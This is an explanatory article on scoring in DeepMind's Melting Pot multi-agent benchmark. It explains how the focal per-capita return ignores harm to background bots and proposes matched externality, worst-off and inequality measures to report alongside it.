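# Harm to background players and the focal-return score in Melting Pot

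## How Melting Pot tests and scores agents

Melting Pot is a suite of multi-player computer games for testing how artificial agents behave among strangers. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released it in 2021, and version 2.0 followed in 2022. The suite belongs to multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which several agents share one world and each learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. A Melting Pot test puts agents that have trained together into a game with unfamiliar players. The main score is the tested agents' average reward. It excludes the unfamiliar players' rewards, so harming those players lowers the score only if it also reduces the tested agents' rewards.

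Melting Pot tests agents with strangers because multi-agent training has a known weakness. A group that plays only with itself can earn high rewards through habits that fail with anyone else. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, saw this in their first experiments. In a game about risky cooperation, some agents trained to maximise the group's reward did about as well in training as their selfish counterparts, but fell closer to random play in the tests. They had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. Melting Pot guards against this problem by testing agents with players held back from training, much as image-recognition programs are tested on pictures they weren't trained on.

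A substrate is the game world without its players, including the map, objects, rules and rewards. The agents under test are the focal population. The held-out players, which the designers call bots, are the background population. A scenario combines a substrate, a background population and a fixed division of the player slots between the two populations. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) count over 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios in *Melting Pot 2.0*.

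### One test, step by step

Clean Up, for example, is a substrate for seven players. Apples grow in an orchard, and a player earns a reward of 1 for each apple it collects. A nearby river fills with pollution at a constant rate. Apples grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier, and they stop growing once pollution passes a certain level. Any player can clean the river, but only by leaving the orchard, so in the short run each does best by collecting apples while others clean. Players can also "zap" one another with a beam that removes any player it hits for 50 game steps.

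Before testing, researchers may train agents however they like, with unlimited access to the substrate but none to the test bots. For their baseline results on Clean Up, Agapiou and colleagues trained seven agents together for a billion steps each. Each agent saw only a small area of the map around itself, as raw pixels.

The evaluators then choose a scenario. In SC 0 of Clean Up (the 2022 report numbers each substrate's scenarios from zero), three slots go to the focal population and four to bots that spend much of their time cleaning and do not react if the focal agents only eat. The evaluators fill each focal slot by a separate random draw from the trained agents, so one agent can occupy two slots. Separate draws also put teams with fixed jobs at a disadvantage. If one trained agent always cleans and the other six always eat, the three focal slots may well include no cleaner.

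The focal agents now play multiple episodes without further learning. The evaluators total each focal player's rewards over an episode and average the totals across focal players and episodes. The number of episodes is a practical choice. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organisers of a public contest in 2023 used 51 held-out scenarios and 80 episodes per submission in the final round.

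### Visitor, resident and universalization modes

The division of slots varies because developers rarely know how common their agents will become. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car maker, whose vehicles might be a small minority of those on the road or most of them.

In visitor mode, the bots outnumber the focal players. SC 0 of Clean Up, for example, has three focal players and four bots. These scenarios usually test whether newcomers can pick up the conventions of an established population and act accordingly. In resident mode, the focal players are the majority. In SC 1 of Clean Up, four focal players share the orchard with three bots that eat and never clean, which tests whether the four can keep cooperating despite so many free riders. Some scenarios have equal numbers of focal players and bots.

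Universalization mode uses no bots. The evaluators draw one policy (an agent's complete rule for choosing actions) from the focal population and put a copy of it in every slot. Leibo and colleagues associate this test with the everyday moral question "how would you like it if everyone behaved like you?" In Clean Up, the test exposes free riders, because seven of them leave the river dirty, and also agents that never stop cleaning to eat. Since every player is focal in this mode, the focal average is the average over all players. The two averages can differ only when bots are present, and most of all in visitor mode, where the majority of players are not counted in the score.

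### How the designers make the bots

The bots are trained with reinforcement learning. A designer starts with the behaviour a scenario requires and looks for a training set-up that produces it.

Sometimes ordinary self-interested training is enough. In Commons Harvest: Open, apples regrow only while other apples remain close by, so a patch that players strip bare never grows back. The two bots in SC 0 of this substrate trained on the game's normal rewards, but alongside other bots that earned extra reward for zapping. They learned to zap readily and, like other self-interested agents on this substrate, to harvest until the patches are gone.

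In other cases the designers added an artificial reward or penalty, called a pseudoreward, during training. The bots in SC 1 of Commons Harvest: Open lost reward every time they used the beam, so they learned never to zap, but they still overharvest. A variant of the game, Commons Harvest: Partnership, needs bots that can share a room of apples with a partner, but preliminary work had shown that agents rarely learn such trust. The designers produced the outward behaviour by penalising the bots in training for crossing the middle of the room. Each trained bot keeps to its own side, guards its own door and harvests sustainably.

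For more elaborate behaviour, the designers train one network to pursue several simple goals on command, switching the goals at random during training. They then write a short script that selects the network's current goal, and they call the result a puppet. For example, some scenarios need a bot whose behaviour depends on what the other player does, as in Coins, a two-player substrate where each coin has the colour of one of the players. A player gets 1 for collecting any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. The bot in SC 2 takes only coins of its own colour until the focal player takes one of them. It then collects every coin it can, of either colour, for the next 100 steps.

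Before adding a bot to a scenario, the designers run it for 10 to 30 episodes with other fixed bots and reject it if it doesn't do what they trained it to do. The final scenario is a short entry in a code file. According to Google DeepMind's documentation for the suite, the entry should specify the substrate, the number of focal agents, the number of bots and the set from which the program draws the bots.

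The bots receive pseudorewards only in training. During a test they collect the substrate's own rewards, as the focal players do, which can differ considerably from the pseudorewards. For example, the cleaning bots in SC 0 of Clean Up rarely eat apples, so they earn little however well they clean.

### The focal per-capita return

The main score has a precise definition. In a form equivalent to the one that Leibo and colleagues give, the focal per-capita return is

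$$\bar{R}(f \mid \mathcal{M}, \mathbf{c}, g) = \mathbb{E}_{\boldsymbol{\pi}}\left[\frac{c_1 R_1(\boldsymbol{\pi}) + c_2 R_2(\boldsymbol{\pi}) + \cdots + c_N R_N(\boldsymbol{\pi})}{m}\right]$$

with these symbols:

- $\mathcal{M}$ is the substrate and $N$ the number of player slots in it.
- $f$ is the focal population and $g$ the background population, each a probability distribution over policies.
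- $\mathbf{c} = (c_1, \ldots, c_N)$ records the division of the slots: $c_i = 1$ if slot $i$ holds a focal player and $c_i = 0$ if it holds a bot.
- $m$ is the number of focal players, that is, the number of ones in $\mathbf{c}$.
- $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is the full set of $N$ policies in play, one for each slot. The policy for a focal slot is a random draw from $f$, and the policy for a bot's slot is a random draw from $g$.
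- $\mathbb{E}_{\boldsymbol{\pi}}$ is the average over those random draws.
- $R_i(\boldsymbol{\pi})$ is the total reward that player $i$ can expect over an episode on $\mathcal{M}$ when these policies play together.

The factor $c_i$ determines whose rewards count. It is 1 for a focal player and 0 for a bot, so a bot's reward drops out of the sum whatever its size. Suppose that in SC 0 of Clean Up the three focal players collect 90, 80 and 70 apples. The focal per-capita return is 80, whether the four bots collect 10 apples each or 60 each. The background per-capita return, the mean total reward of the bots, would be 10 in the first case and 60 in the second. The collective return, the summed reward of all seven players, would be 280 or 480. Leibo and colleagues chose the focal mean as a clear measure for comparing algorithms and list the background mean among secondary metrics.

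The bots still affect the score, because each focal player's expected reward depends on the full set of policies $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. Whatever a bot does to the apples, the river or the focal players changes what those players earn. In SC 5 of Coins, the bot takes only coins of its own colour and never retaliates. When a focal player takes a coin of the bot's colour, the focal player gains 1 and the bot loses 2, but the score counts only the focal player's gain. Agapiou and colleagues accordingly state that the focal agent does best in this scenario by ignoring colour. In SC 2, the bot responds to the same act by also taking coins of the focal player's colour for 100 steps, and the focal player loses 2 for each one. The focal agent therefore does best there by leaving the bot's coins alone. The bot's loss from the stolen coin is the same in both scenarios and has zero weight in both, so the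 best strategy differs only because of the focal player's later losses.

Harm to other focal players counts toward the score, which averages the rewards of all focal players. A population that attacks indiscriminately will lower its own score in resident mode, where most of its victims are its own members.

### From raw rewards to a score between 0 and 1

Raw returns differ so much from one substrate to another that the designers rescale them. In each scenario they give the worst agent in their comparison a score of 0 and the best a score of 1, and place the rest in proportion:

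$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{agent's return} - \text{worst return}}{\text{best return} - \text{worst return}}$$

All three returns are focal per-capita returns. An agent that picks its actions at random usually marks the bottom of the range, and an exploiter usually marks the top. Agapiou and colleagues train the exploiter for a billion steps directly on a single test scenario, with its own return as the only reward. Unlike the agents under test, the exploiter has therefore had long practice against the scenario's bots.

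A score near 1 therefore usually means that an agent has done about as well for itself as an exploiter, an agent that specialises in maximising its own return against that background population. How a competent exploiter behaves depends on the bots. Against the unconditional cooperator in SC 5 of Coins, it takes coins of both colours, so an agent that spares the bot's coins will score lower. Where bots retaliate, it learns to avoid provoking them.

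The two reference agents, the exploiter and the random agent, do not always set the upper and lower bounds as intended. In Clean Up and Commons Harvest: Open, Leibo and colleagues found that exploiters sometimes failed because several of them shared the focal slots, each maximising its own reward in a game that requires cooperation. They suggest that exploiters that share rewards with each other might give a better upper bound. The 2022 report lists more than a dozen scenarios in which the exploiter did no better than the random agent, including SC 1 of Clean Up. In such cases one of the ordinary trained agents sets the upper bound, and Agapiou and colleagues warn that this makes the normalised scores look artificially high.

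Scores in Coins are also distorted, because the random agent's large negative return stretches the scale downwards. In a hypothetical case where the random agent gets −100 and the best agent gets 20, an agent with a return of zero scores 0.83. The trained agents' Coins scores in the 2022 experiments looked strong, though none of the agents had learned to cooperate there.

The 2023 contest used a slightly different scale. According to AIcrowd, the platform that hosted it, the worst baseline from the 2022 report scored 0 in each scenario and the best scored 1. The organisers averaged the results over the scenarios of each substrate and then over the four substrates in the contest. *Beyond the high score* (2025), an analysis of the entries, explains that a score above 1 means a population beat the best baseline, and a score below 0 means it did worse than the worst. Eight of the 23 teams in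 the final round finished above 1.

### Externalities

To say what a focal population does to the bots, one needs a point of comparison. A bot's return on its own mixes the effect of the focal players with the difficulty of the game and the bot's own habits. An externality is the change in co-players' return when the tested agents take the place of a reference policy, with the substrate, the bots and the division of slots held constant:

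$$\text{externality} = \bar{B}(f) - \bar{B}(r)$$

Here $\bar{B}(f)$ is the background per-capita return when the tested population $f$ fills the focal slots, and $\bar{B}(r)$ is the return when the reference policy $r$ fills them. A negative difference means that the background bots earn less than they would beside the reference policy. Leibo and colleagues reserve "negative externalities" for side effects that harm the wider population but not the focal one. The difference also includes losses that the focal players share.

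The 2021 suite's version of the prisoner's dilemma shows how much a visitor's externality depends on the reference policy. Two players who cooperate get 3 each. If one defects on a cooperator, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose a single focal visitor meets bots that always cooperate. Compared with a reference policy that cooperates, a visitor that defects gains 1 in each encounter and has an externality of −3 for the bot, but its externality is zero if the reference policy also defects.

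The size of an externality does not depend on what the agents intended. In the suite's Stag Hunt, two players who both choose "stag" get 4 each, a player who chooses "hare" always gets 2, and a player who chooses "stag" against "hare" gets nothing. A visitor that maximises its own return among stag-playing bots will play stag, which raises its partner's payoff from 0 to 4 compared with a hare-playing reference. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same selfish objective leads to defection, which lowers the partner's payoff. Agents can also cause losses through clumsiness. In SC 0 of Collaborative Cooking, where players prepare soup in a shared kitchen, Agapiou and colleagues found that the random agent outscored every trained population because it stayed out of the competent bots' way, while the trained agents interfered with them. Such interference is a negative externality whenever it reduces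 the bots' reward, even though the interfering agents gain nothing from it.

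## The case for scoring only the focal population

Leibo and colleagues knew that their main score omits losses like these, which the secondary metrics can capture. They still left the bots out of that score, largely because of what they wanted a benchmark to do.

### One number for very different games

When Melting Pot came out, multi-agent reinforcement learning had no widely accepted set of tests, so researchers found it hard to compare algorithms directly. Leibo and colleagues contrasted this with image recognition, where ImageNet, a shared collection of labelled pictures, had given competing groups a common benchmark. They wanted a metric that was rigorous, easy to interpret and good at showing which problems remained unsolved.

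The focal mean suits that purpose. The games have two to sixteen players and range from pure competition to pure cooperation, but researchers can calculate the average earnings of the agents under test in all of them. It also depends mainly on the agents that researchers want to compare. In SC 2 of Fruit Market, a trading game, one focal farmer joins 11 bots. If the focal farmer earns 12 more and the bots' earnings don't change, the focal mean rises by 12, while the mean over all twelve players rises by 1.

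Having a common score made it easier for Melting Pot's designers to notice a reversal between their two reports and look for its cause. Of the three main algorithms in the 2021 experiments, V-MPO came first and a simpler one, A3C, came last. In 2022 the simpler algorithm, renamed ACB, came first. Agapiou and colleagues attribute this mainly to the addition of PopArt, a component that helps an agent learn when rewards vary greatly in size, and which V-MPO already had.

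But an average can hide differences in what entries do well, and Leibo and colleagues warn that a ranking depends on how much each scenario contributes to the total. *Beyond the high score* examines the 2023 contest using labels for the cooperative demands of each scenario, such as reciprocity or following a convention. It estimates each entry's chance of success when a demand was present and when it was absent. Some low-ranked entries did better than higher-ranked ones on reciprocity and convention following, while the higher-ranked entries had an advantage where these demands were absent. The estimates are rough, because some labels apply to only a handful of scenarios. They also come entirely from focal returns, so they don't measure the bots' welfare. Even so, they suggest that a higher average doesn't necessarily mean stronger social skills.

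The successor to the 2023 contest tests agents built on large language models. Its report, *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), describes the new contest as part of the Melting Pot tradition and calls for metrics that capture the many aspects of cooperation.

### Why the collective return fails in zero-sum games

Agapiou and colleagues object to using the collective return across the whole suite because it is always zero in zero-sum games, where any gain for one player is an equal loss for the others.

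As an invented example, suppose that a focal agent and a bot play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors. The winner of a round gets 1, the loser gets −1, and a draw gives both players 0. A strong focal agent wins 70 rounds and loses 20, so it earns 50 and the bot earns −50. A weak one wins 20 and loses 70, so it earns −50 and the bot earns 50. The focal return puts the two agents 100 points apart. The collective return is zero for both, because

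$$R_{\text{focal}} + R_{\text{bot}} = 0$$

however well or badly they play. The bot's return adds no information here, since it is the focal return with the sign reversed. For this reason Leibo and colleagues left purely competitive games out when they measured background returns.

In some team games the collective return would be misleading. Hidden Agenda has four crewmates, who collect gems, and one impostor, who tries to freeze them. All members of a team get the same reward, which is the negative of the other team's reward. If each winner gets 1 and each loser gets −1, the five rewards add to 3 when the crewmates win and to −3 when the impostor wins. In SC 1 the focal agent is the impostor, so the collective return would rank an impostor that loses above one that wins.

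The zero-sum objection rules out the collective return as a single measure for the whole suite, but it doesn't show that the focal mean is better in games where the total can change. In Coins, for example, taking a coin of one's own colour raises the total by 1, and taking one of the other colour lowers it by 1. Agapiou and colleagues say that a clear majority of their scenarios have mixed incentives. All four substrates in the 2023 contest had mixed motives, so the objection gave its organisers no reason to avoid the collective return.

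### Capability and deployment

The designers also distinguish whether agents can cope with strangers from whether they are fit for practical use. A maker of self-driving cars might first want to know whether its cars can find their way through unfamiliar traffic, and then whether they hold up other drivers. The focal return is meant for the first question, and the secondary metrics are for the second. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the bots' average return may indicate how the agents would affect people, and also propose measuring inequality among the bots' returns.

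An invented episode of Coins illustrates a good scientific reason to keep the two apart. Suppose 40 coins of each colour appear, and the bot takes only its own colour and never retaliates. The table compares three focal agents.

| Focal agent | Focal return | Bot's return | Collective return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes all 40 of its own coins and 20 of the bot's | 60 | −20 | 40 |
| Takes only its own 40 coins | 40 | 40 | 80 |
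| Stands still | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The collective return gives the same result for a skilled thief and an agent that can't play at all. Anyone trying to improve a learning algorithm needs to know which of the two they have, and the focal return makes that clear.

However, the focal return measures an agent's ability to collect coins together with its willingness to do so at the bot's expense. The agent in the second row may be just as good at collecting coins as the thief, but it scores 40 rather than 60 because it leaves the bot's coins alone. A reader who takes the score as a measure of ability alone will mistake this restraint for a lack of skill.

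The separation also fits poorly with the designers' own aims. Agapiou and colleagues complain that AI research has split into one branch that builds capabilities and another that studies social consequences, and that the first often consults the second only after building a system. They offer Melting Pot as a way to make capabilities research less "solipsistic", meaning less blind to other agents. Leaving effects on other agents out of the main score and checking them later preserves part of that split.

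Trivedi and colleagues, who organised the 2023 contest, add that social abilities can serve opposite purposes. An agent that can make credible commitments can use them to keep a peaceful agreement or to coerce someone. The organisers wanted to encourage abilities that help cooperation more than other purposes, and measuring capability alone can't identify them.

### When harm lowers the score

In many scenarios, agents that harm the bots also lower their own scores, so leaving the bots out of the score matters less there. Some bots in Coins retaliate. In the contest's prisoner's dilemma, three of the six practice scenarios contained "grim" bots, which cooperate until they have suffered a set number of defections, between one and three, and then defect in every later interaction. Other bots withdraw their help. The single bot in SC 4 of Clean Up cleans the river only when at least two other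 players are cleaning, so if all six focal players stay in the orchard, the bot doesn't clean either.

The rules of the game can also penalize focal players for harming others. In Commons Harvest, a missing apple regrows with a probability of 0.025 per step if at least three apples remain nearby, 0.005 if there are two and 0.001 if there is one. Players who overharvest therefore reduce their own future harvest along with everyone else's. The link is more direct in Daycare, a game for a parent and a child. A child that goes 200 steps without eating has a tantrum for 100 steps, during which the parent can't earn any reward, so a focal parent that lets a bot child go hungry that long loses reward too.

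These penalties exist only where the designers built them in. In Gift Refinements, when a player gives away a raw token, it becomes three tokens of a more refined type. The bots in SC 0 keep giving to the focal player even if it never gives back. A player that steals in SC 5 of Coins likewise faces no penalty.

The focal agent can also lose far less than the background player it harms. In Boat Race, two players row each boat across a river to reach apples. If both paddle, the boat moves one place every three steps. If one of them flails instead, the boat has only a 10% chance of moving, and a partner who paddles loses 0.5. According to Agapiou and colleagues, a focal player that flails beside a paddling bot gets a lower reward on average and causes large negative rewards for the bot. In another scenario with the same kind of bot, they call flailing a reasonable strategy, though slightly worse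 than paddling. The focal score therefore falls because the boat is slower, but it doesn't include the bot's losses.

Whether a bot retaliates also depends on timing. A grim bot that retaliates after two defections does not respond to the first, and no bot can retaliate once the episode is over. Agapiou and colleagues note that in Commons Harvest even a lone player has a reason to take the last apple in a patch when the episode is about to end.

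### If everyone behaved alike

Leibo and colleagues had a further safeguard in universalization mode, which fills every slot with copies of one policy. An agent that profits from others' restraint loses that advantage when all the others are copies of it. They say a population such as a fleet of self-driving cars must pass this test, perform well across social situations, and deal with unfamiliar individuals, who may be human.

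In Coins, for example, if two copies ignore colour, their gains and losses cancel out on average, and both end up with about zero. If both take only their own colour, every coin is worth 1 to the pair. The test would therefore favour the considerate policy, even though ignoring colour earns more against the unconditional cooperator in SC 5.

Universalization mode can't show how an agent treats strangers, because every player is a copy of the same agent. An agent may behave differently towards its copies, as the top-ranked contest entry did. Its programmers wrote a routine for Territory: Rooms, a nine-player game in which players claim walls for reward. Each agent begins by turning and firing its claiming beam in a fixed sequence, and it treats any neighbour that doesn't do the same as an outsider and a target. Nine copies would all perform the sequence and find no outsiders to attack, so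 they would look peaceful.

A poor result doesn't always point to selfishness either. In Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles, where players must keep two chains of reactions running, agents trained with an algorithm called OPRE did well in training and in the other tests but badly in universalization mode. Leibo and colleagues explain that some of these agents had specialised and relied on others to do the remaining work. A specialist can be useful to everyone on a mixed team, but a group of seven or eight copies of that specialist can still fail. The designers included the mode mainly to diagnose such failures, and the protocol in the 2022 report describes only resident and visitor modes.

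### Cooperative intelligence in the 2023 contest

The contest organisers made a more ambitious claim for the focal return. Trivedi and colleagues define cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals "in ways that also promote social welfare", across a wide range of environments and co-players. They were inspired by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's well-known definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments. The reference to social welfare makes the contest's version cooperative.

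They define social welfare as the sum of all players' returns, including the bots':

$$w = R_1 + R_2 + \cdots + R_N$$

Their measure of cooperative intelligence, however, is the average focal per-capita return:

$$CI(F) = \mathbb{E}_{S \sim P}\left[\bar{R}(F(\mathcal{M}) \mid S)\right]$$

Here $F$ is the training algorithm, $F(\mathcal{M})$ is the focal population it produces on substrate $\mathcal{M}$, and $P$ is the distribution of scenarios $S$. Social welfare $w$ does not appear in the second formula and enters only through the choice of scenarios, which the organisers restricted to those where an agent can achieve its goals while promoting social welfare.

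The Cooperative AI Foundation's contest announcement, *Melting Pot Contest 2023*, stated that agents must cooperate to attain a high per-capita return, for example by settling on arrangements that benefit everyone or by punishing defectors. This is a stronger condition than the one in the organisers' later report, which requires only that success and social welfare can go together. The focal return can stand in for welfare only if the policy that earns the focal players the most is also good for total welfare.

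In some scenarios, focal players can raise their own return and the total together. In SC 0 of Clean Up, for example, the bots do the cleaning, and focal players who just collect apples raise both. But the contest's practice set also included a prisoner's dilemma in which focal agents visit unconditional cooperators. A visitor that cooperates there does well and promotes social welfare at the same time, but with the payoffs from the 2021 suite, defecting earns it 1 more and cuts the pair's total from 6 to 4.

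A defender of the score can reply that the contest averaged over many scenarios and that agents did not know in advance which bots they would meet. Defecting on a stranger brings one extra point, but if the stranger is a hair-trigger grim bot, the visitor gives up the 3 points from every later round of cooperation with it. A cautious agent might therefore do best to cooperate with everyone. Resident mode strengthens the incentive to cooperate, since indiscriminate defection there also harms other focal players. The organisers assumed that agents trained by reinforcement learning would not exploit the difference between focal players and bots, but they had not allowed for hand-written entries, which did.

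This defence works only if agents can't tell their co-players apart. Melting Pot is designed to reward agents that can, since newcomers in visitor mode often need to adapt to the residents. An agent that learns to recognise a grim bot and cooperate with it can use the same skill to recognise an unconditional cooperator and exploit it, and both behaviours raise the focal return.

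## The case for reporting effects on background players beside the score

An agent that exploits an unconditional cooperator raises its own score, but that score doesn't include the cooperator's loss, which has to be measured separately. The secondary metrics that Leibo and colleagues proposed in 2021 would measure it, and Agapiou and colleagues repeated the proposal almost word for word in 2022. These metrics come from the same test scenarios as the main score.

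The designers suggest only tentatively that losses among the bots may indicate effects on people. They are right to be cautious, because many of the bots learned from pseudorewards, and a person who kept losing apples might retaliate or leave, while a bot carries on as before. A fall in the bots' return is better treated as a reason to investigate than as an estimate of harm to people.

A stronger reason to measure the bots' returns is to detect side effects that don't harm the focal population. This reason applies even if the bots don't resemble people. The designers share this concern with AI safety researchers. If a focal agent takes something from a bot that can't respond, more testing with the focal return will never detect the loss.

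### From a raw return to an externality

A low background return isn't by itself a sign of harm. Bots that earn 5 each might be dedicated cleaners that would earn only 3 with other players, while bots that earn 40 might be harvesters that would have earned 60 with less harmful players.

The designers' proposal doesn't name a policy to compare with. They write of the "introduction" of the focal population, which suggests comparing games with and without that population. However, removing players changes the game. Version 2.0 can build a substrate for different numbers of players, within limits, but Clean Up with four players has fewer potential cleaners and fewer competitors for apples than Clean Up with seven. It is simpler to keep every slot filled and put a reference policy in the focal ones.

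Over $K$ matched test episodes, the externality is the average difference

$$E(f, r) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[B_k(f) - B_k(r)\right]$$

where $B_k(f)$ and $B_k(r)$ are the bots' mean total rewards in episode $k$ beside the tested agents and beside the reference policy. Both runs of an episode use the same bots in the same slots and the same random seed, a number that fixes the program's sequence of random draws.

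Matching the runs removes some of the luck from the comparison. The variance of a difference between two quantities $X$ and $Y$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}(X - Y) = \mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Y) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X, Y)$$

Suppose the bots' return has a standard deviation of 10 under either policy. If the runs are independent, the difference between the two returns has a standard deviation of about 14. If matching produces a correlation of 0.8 between the returns, that falls to about 6, and an evaluator needs only a fifth as many episodes for the same precision. The benefit will often be smaller in practice, because the two runs diverge once the focal players act differently, and the same random draw may then affect a different apple.

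The evaluator also has to check that the software matches the runs. Google DeepMind's *Changelog*, the suite's public revision record, lists two early faults with seeds, both fixed in October 2021. One made a second episode reuse the seed of the first. Since December 2022 the program has drawn the bots again at the start of every scenario episode, so two runs of the same scenario may contain different bots. The changelog also lists a Clean Up scenario from the 2023 contest that contains the wrong bot. An externality measured in that scenario would apply to a different population from the intended one, so it helps to record which bots took part.

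Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *CEO Arena*, use a similar matched design for AI agents that run competing companies in a simulated market.

### Choosing the reference policy

Clean Up is a good test of reference policies, because everyone benefits from a clean river whoever does the work. An invented scenario has three focal players and four bots. The bots clean whenever the river is dirty and eat the rest of the time. While the river stays clean, there are more apples than the players can eat, so the time a bot has to spend cleaning limits its earnings.

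The tested agents are free riders that eat and never clean. Each bot earns 40 alongside them. The table shows what the bots would earn alongside each of four possible references, and the resulting externality.

| Reference in the focal slots | Bots' return beside the reference | Externality of the free riders |
|---|---|---|
| Idle agents, which stand still | 40 | 0 |
| Random agents, which sometimes zap the bots | 34 | +6 |
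| More bots of the same kind, which do their share of cleaning | 50 | −10 |
| Cooperative agents, which do most of the cleaning | 60 | −20 |

The free riders behave the same way in every row. They look harmless compared with idle agents, because neither group cleans and there are apples to spare. Compared with agents that contribute, they leave each bot with 10 or 20 fewer apples, while compared with random agents they even appear to help the bots.

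An idle agent comes closest to showing what would happen if the focal players weren't there. It is easy to build, and the contest's practice scenarios for Territory: Rooms already included bots that do nothing. But an idle agent isn't always neutral. In Boat Race an idle rower leaves its partner to paddle alone, and in Daycare an idle parent may leave a child hungry, so almost any active agent looks helpful by comparison. The idle reference can also hide exploitation. With the payoffs of the 2021 prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator gets 0 from an encounter with a defector, the same as it gets from a partner that never turns up.

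Random agents are already part of Melting Pot's normalisation. According to AIcrowd's *Evaluation Score Update*, the 2023 contest's leaderboard at first used random play as its zero point, before the organisers corrected the scale to match the 2022 report. Random play works as a zero point because it usually earns little, but it is a poor standard of harmlessness because its effect on the bots varies so much from game to game. In Coins, a random agent takes the other player's coins about as readily as its own. In the shared kitchen of Collaborative Cooking, random agents did better than the trained agents by staying out of the way.

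Filling the focal slots with another background bot shows how the residents would have fared with another bot like them instead of the focal agent. This takes little extra work because the bots already exist. But where the bots are free riders or aggressors, the standard is low, and an agent that behaves equally badly has an externality near zero. In games with different roles, the bots may also lack a policy for the focal player's role, because players in different roles can have different observations and actions.

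A cooperative policy sets the most demanding standard, but someone has to decide what it should do in each scenario. In Allelopathic Harvest, players plant berries of different colours. The residents' convention is to plant green in one of the contest's practice scenarios and red in another, so a visitor that always plants green would cooperate with the first group and disrupt the second. In a zero-sum game, a visitor can help the bot only by losing to it.

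The choice matters less for comparing agents than for deciding whether an agent does harm. For two tested populations $f_1$ and $f_2$ in the same scenario,

$$E(f_1, r) - E(f_2, r) = \bar{B}(f_1) - \bar{B}(f_2)$$

because the reference's return cancels. Any fixed reference therefore puts the tested populations in the same order, and only the zero point moves. Researchers who want to know which of two algorithms is easier on the bots can simply compare raw background returns. Those who want to call an algorithm harmful have to defend their reference.

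A sensible default reference is another background bot wherever the roles allow it, with an idle agent added as a check. If the two externalities have the same sign, the conclusion is fairly secure. If they differ, as in the example, the tested agents withhold a benefit but don't take anything away. Yan and colleagues made a similar check at one random seed, comparing their main reference, a rule-based manager, with one that leaves a company's opening policies unchanged. The two references gave the same sign for the effect on the whole market for seven of eight agents.

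The harm also depends on the number of focal players. Trivedi and colleagues point out that one agent overconsuming a shared resource may do no harm in a large group, while many doing so at once can be disastrous. We therefore can't predict the effect of six residents by measuring the externality of one visitor and multiplying by six.

### Inequality among the bots

A mean can hide a large loss to one bot if the others gain. Leibo and colleagues, following 2017 work by Perolat and colleagues, proposed an inequality measure that can reveal such a loss. *Meltingpot initial trials*, a user's account of early experiments with the suite, includes a Gini-based equality measure from the same 2017 work.

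For $n$ bots with returns $b_1, \ldots, b_n$, the Gini coefficient is

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|b_i - b_j|}{2n\sum_{i} b_i}$$

The numerator adds up the differences in return between the bots in every pair, counting each pair twice, and the denominator scales the result by the bots' total return. If four bots earn 20 each, $G$ is 0. If they earn 10, 20, 20 and 30, the numerator is 120, the denominator is 640, and $G$ is about 0.19. If one bot earns 80 and the others nothing, $G$ is 0.75, the maximum for four bots whose returns are never negative.

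The measure fails when returns can be negative, as in Boat Race, where a bot loses reward by paddling beside a flailing partner. The next table starts with the bots that earn 10, 20, 20 and 30 and subtracts the same amount from all four returns, so the gaps between them never change.

| Bots' returns | Total | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 20, 30 | 80 | 0.19 |
| −5, 5, 5, 15 | 20 | 0.75 |
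| −9, 1, 1, 11 | 4 | 3.75 |
| −10, 0, 0, 10 | 0 | undefined |
| −15, −5, −5, 5 | −20 | −0.75 |

As the total approaches zero, the coefficient grows without limit, and below zero it changes sign. This is most likely to happen in scenarios where the bots suffer heavy losses, which are the ones of most interest here. A safer measure is the average gap between two bots, which is 10 in every row. It is in the game's units, so it can't be compared across substrates, but it remains meaningful whatever the total is.

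Even when returns are positive, a measure of inequality can't replace the externality. If the focal agents halve every bot's return, the Gini coefficient stays the same. If they reduce bots earning 10, 20, 20 and 30 to 10 each, the coefficient falls to zero although the group has lost half its income. With a single bot, as in Coins, there is no inequality to measure. Where there are several bots, the evaluator should calculate inequality within each episode before averaging. Otherwise, agents that rob a different bot each episode will seem to treat all of them alike.

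### A minimal report for each scenario

Four figures would cover the main points. The table continues the Clean Up example, with more bots of the same kind as the reference.

| Figure | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Focal per-capita return | 90 |
| Externality | −10 (bots earn 40 instead of 50) |
| Spread of the externality over 80 matched episodes | standard deviation of 12 |
| Return of the worst-off bot | 22 (41 beside the reference) |

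The spread helps a reader tell a real effect from chance. With 80 episodes and a standard deviation of 12, the standard error of the mean is $12/\sqrt{80}$, or about 1.3. An externality of −10 is far larger than that, but one of −2 could easily be chance. Yan and colleagues, for example, examined 56 pairings of an agent with a rival and found only four in which the average effect exceeded its standard deviation over five runs.

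The spread across episodes shows how much the result depends on luck during the test, but not whether the training algorithm would produce similar agents again. Agapiou and colleagues trained each algorithm three times on every substrate, so they could calculate an externality for each training run. If one run produces agents that steal and the other two don't, a single average would be misleading.

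The worst-off bot's return is the lowest return any bot earns in an episode, averaged over episodes. For simplicity, Trivedi and colleagues defined social welfare as the sum of returns, but they mentioned alternatives, including Rawlsian welfare, which judges a group by its worst-off member. The worst-off bot's return works with negative returns and needs little explanation, but it can miss harm to a bot that would otherwise have earned a high return. If two bots earn 0 and 50 beside the reference but 0 and 10 beside the tested agents, the lowest return is 0 in both cases, although one bot has lost 40. The mean externality of −20 reflects that loss, so a reader needs both figures.

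### What the software records and what the runs would cost

The contest organisers already had the background players' returns. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* plots focal and background returns side by side for the top 12 teams on each of the four substrates, and concludes that the comparison supports using other metrics in addition to the focal mean. However, the plots show raw returns, which allow comparisons between teams but don't show whether any team did harm relative to a reference.

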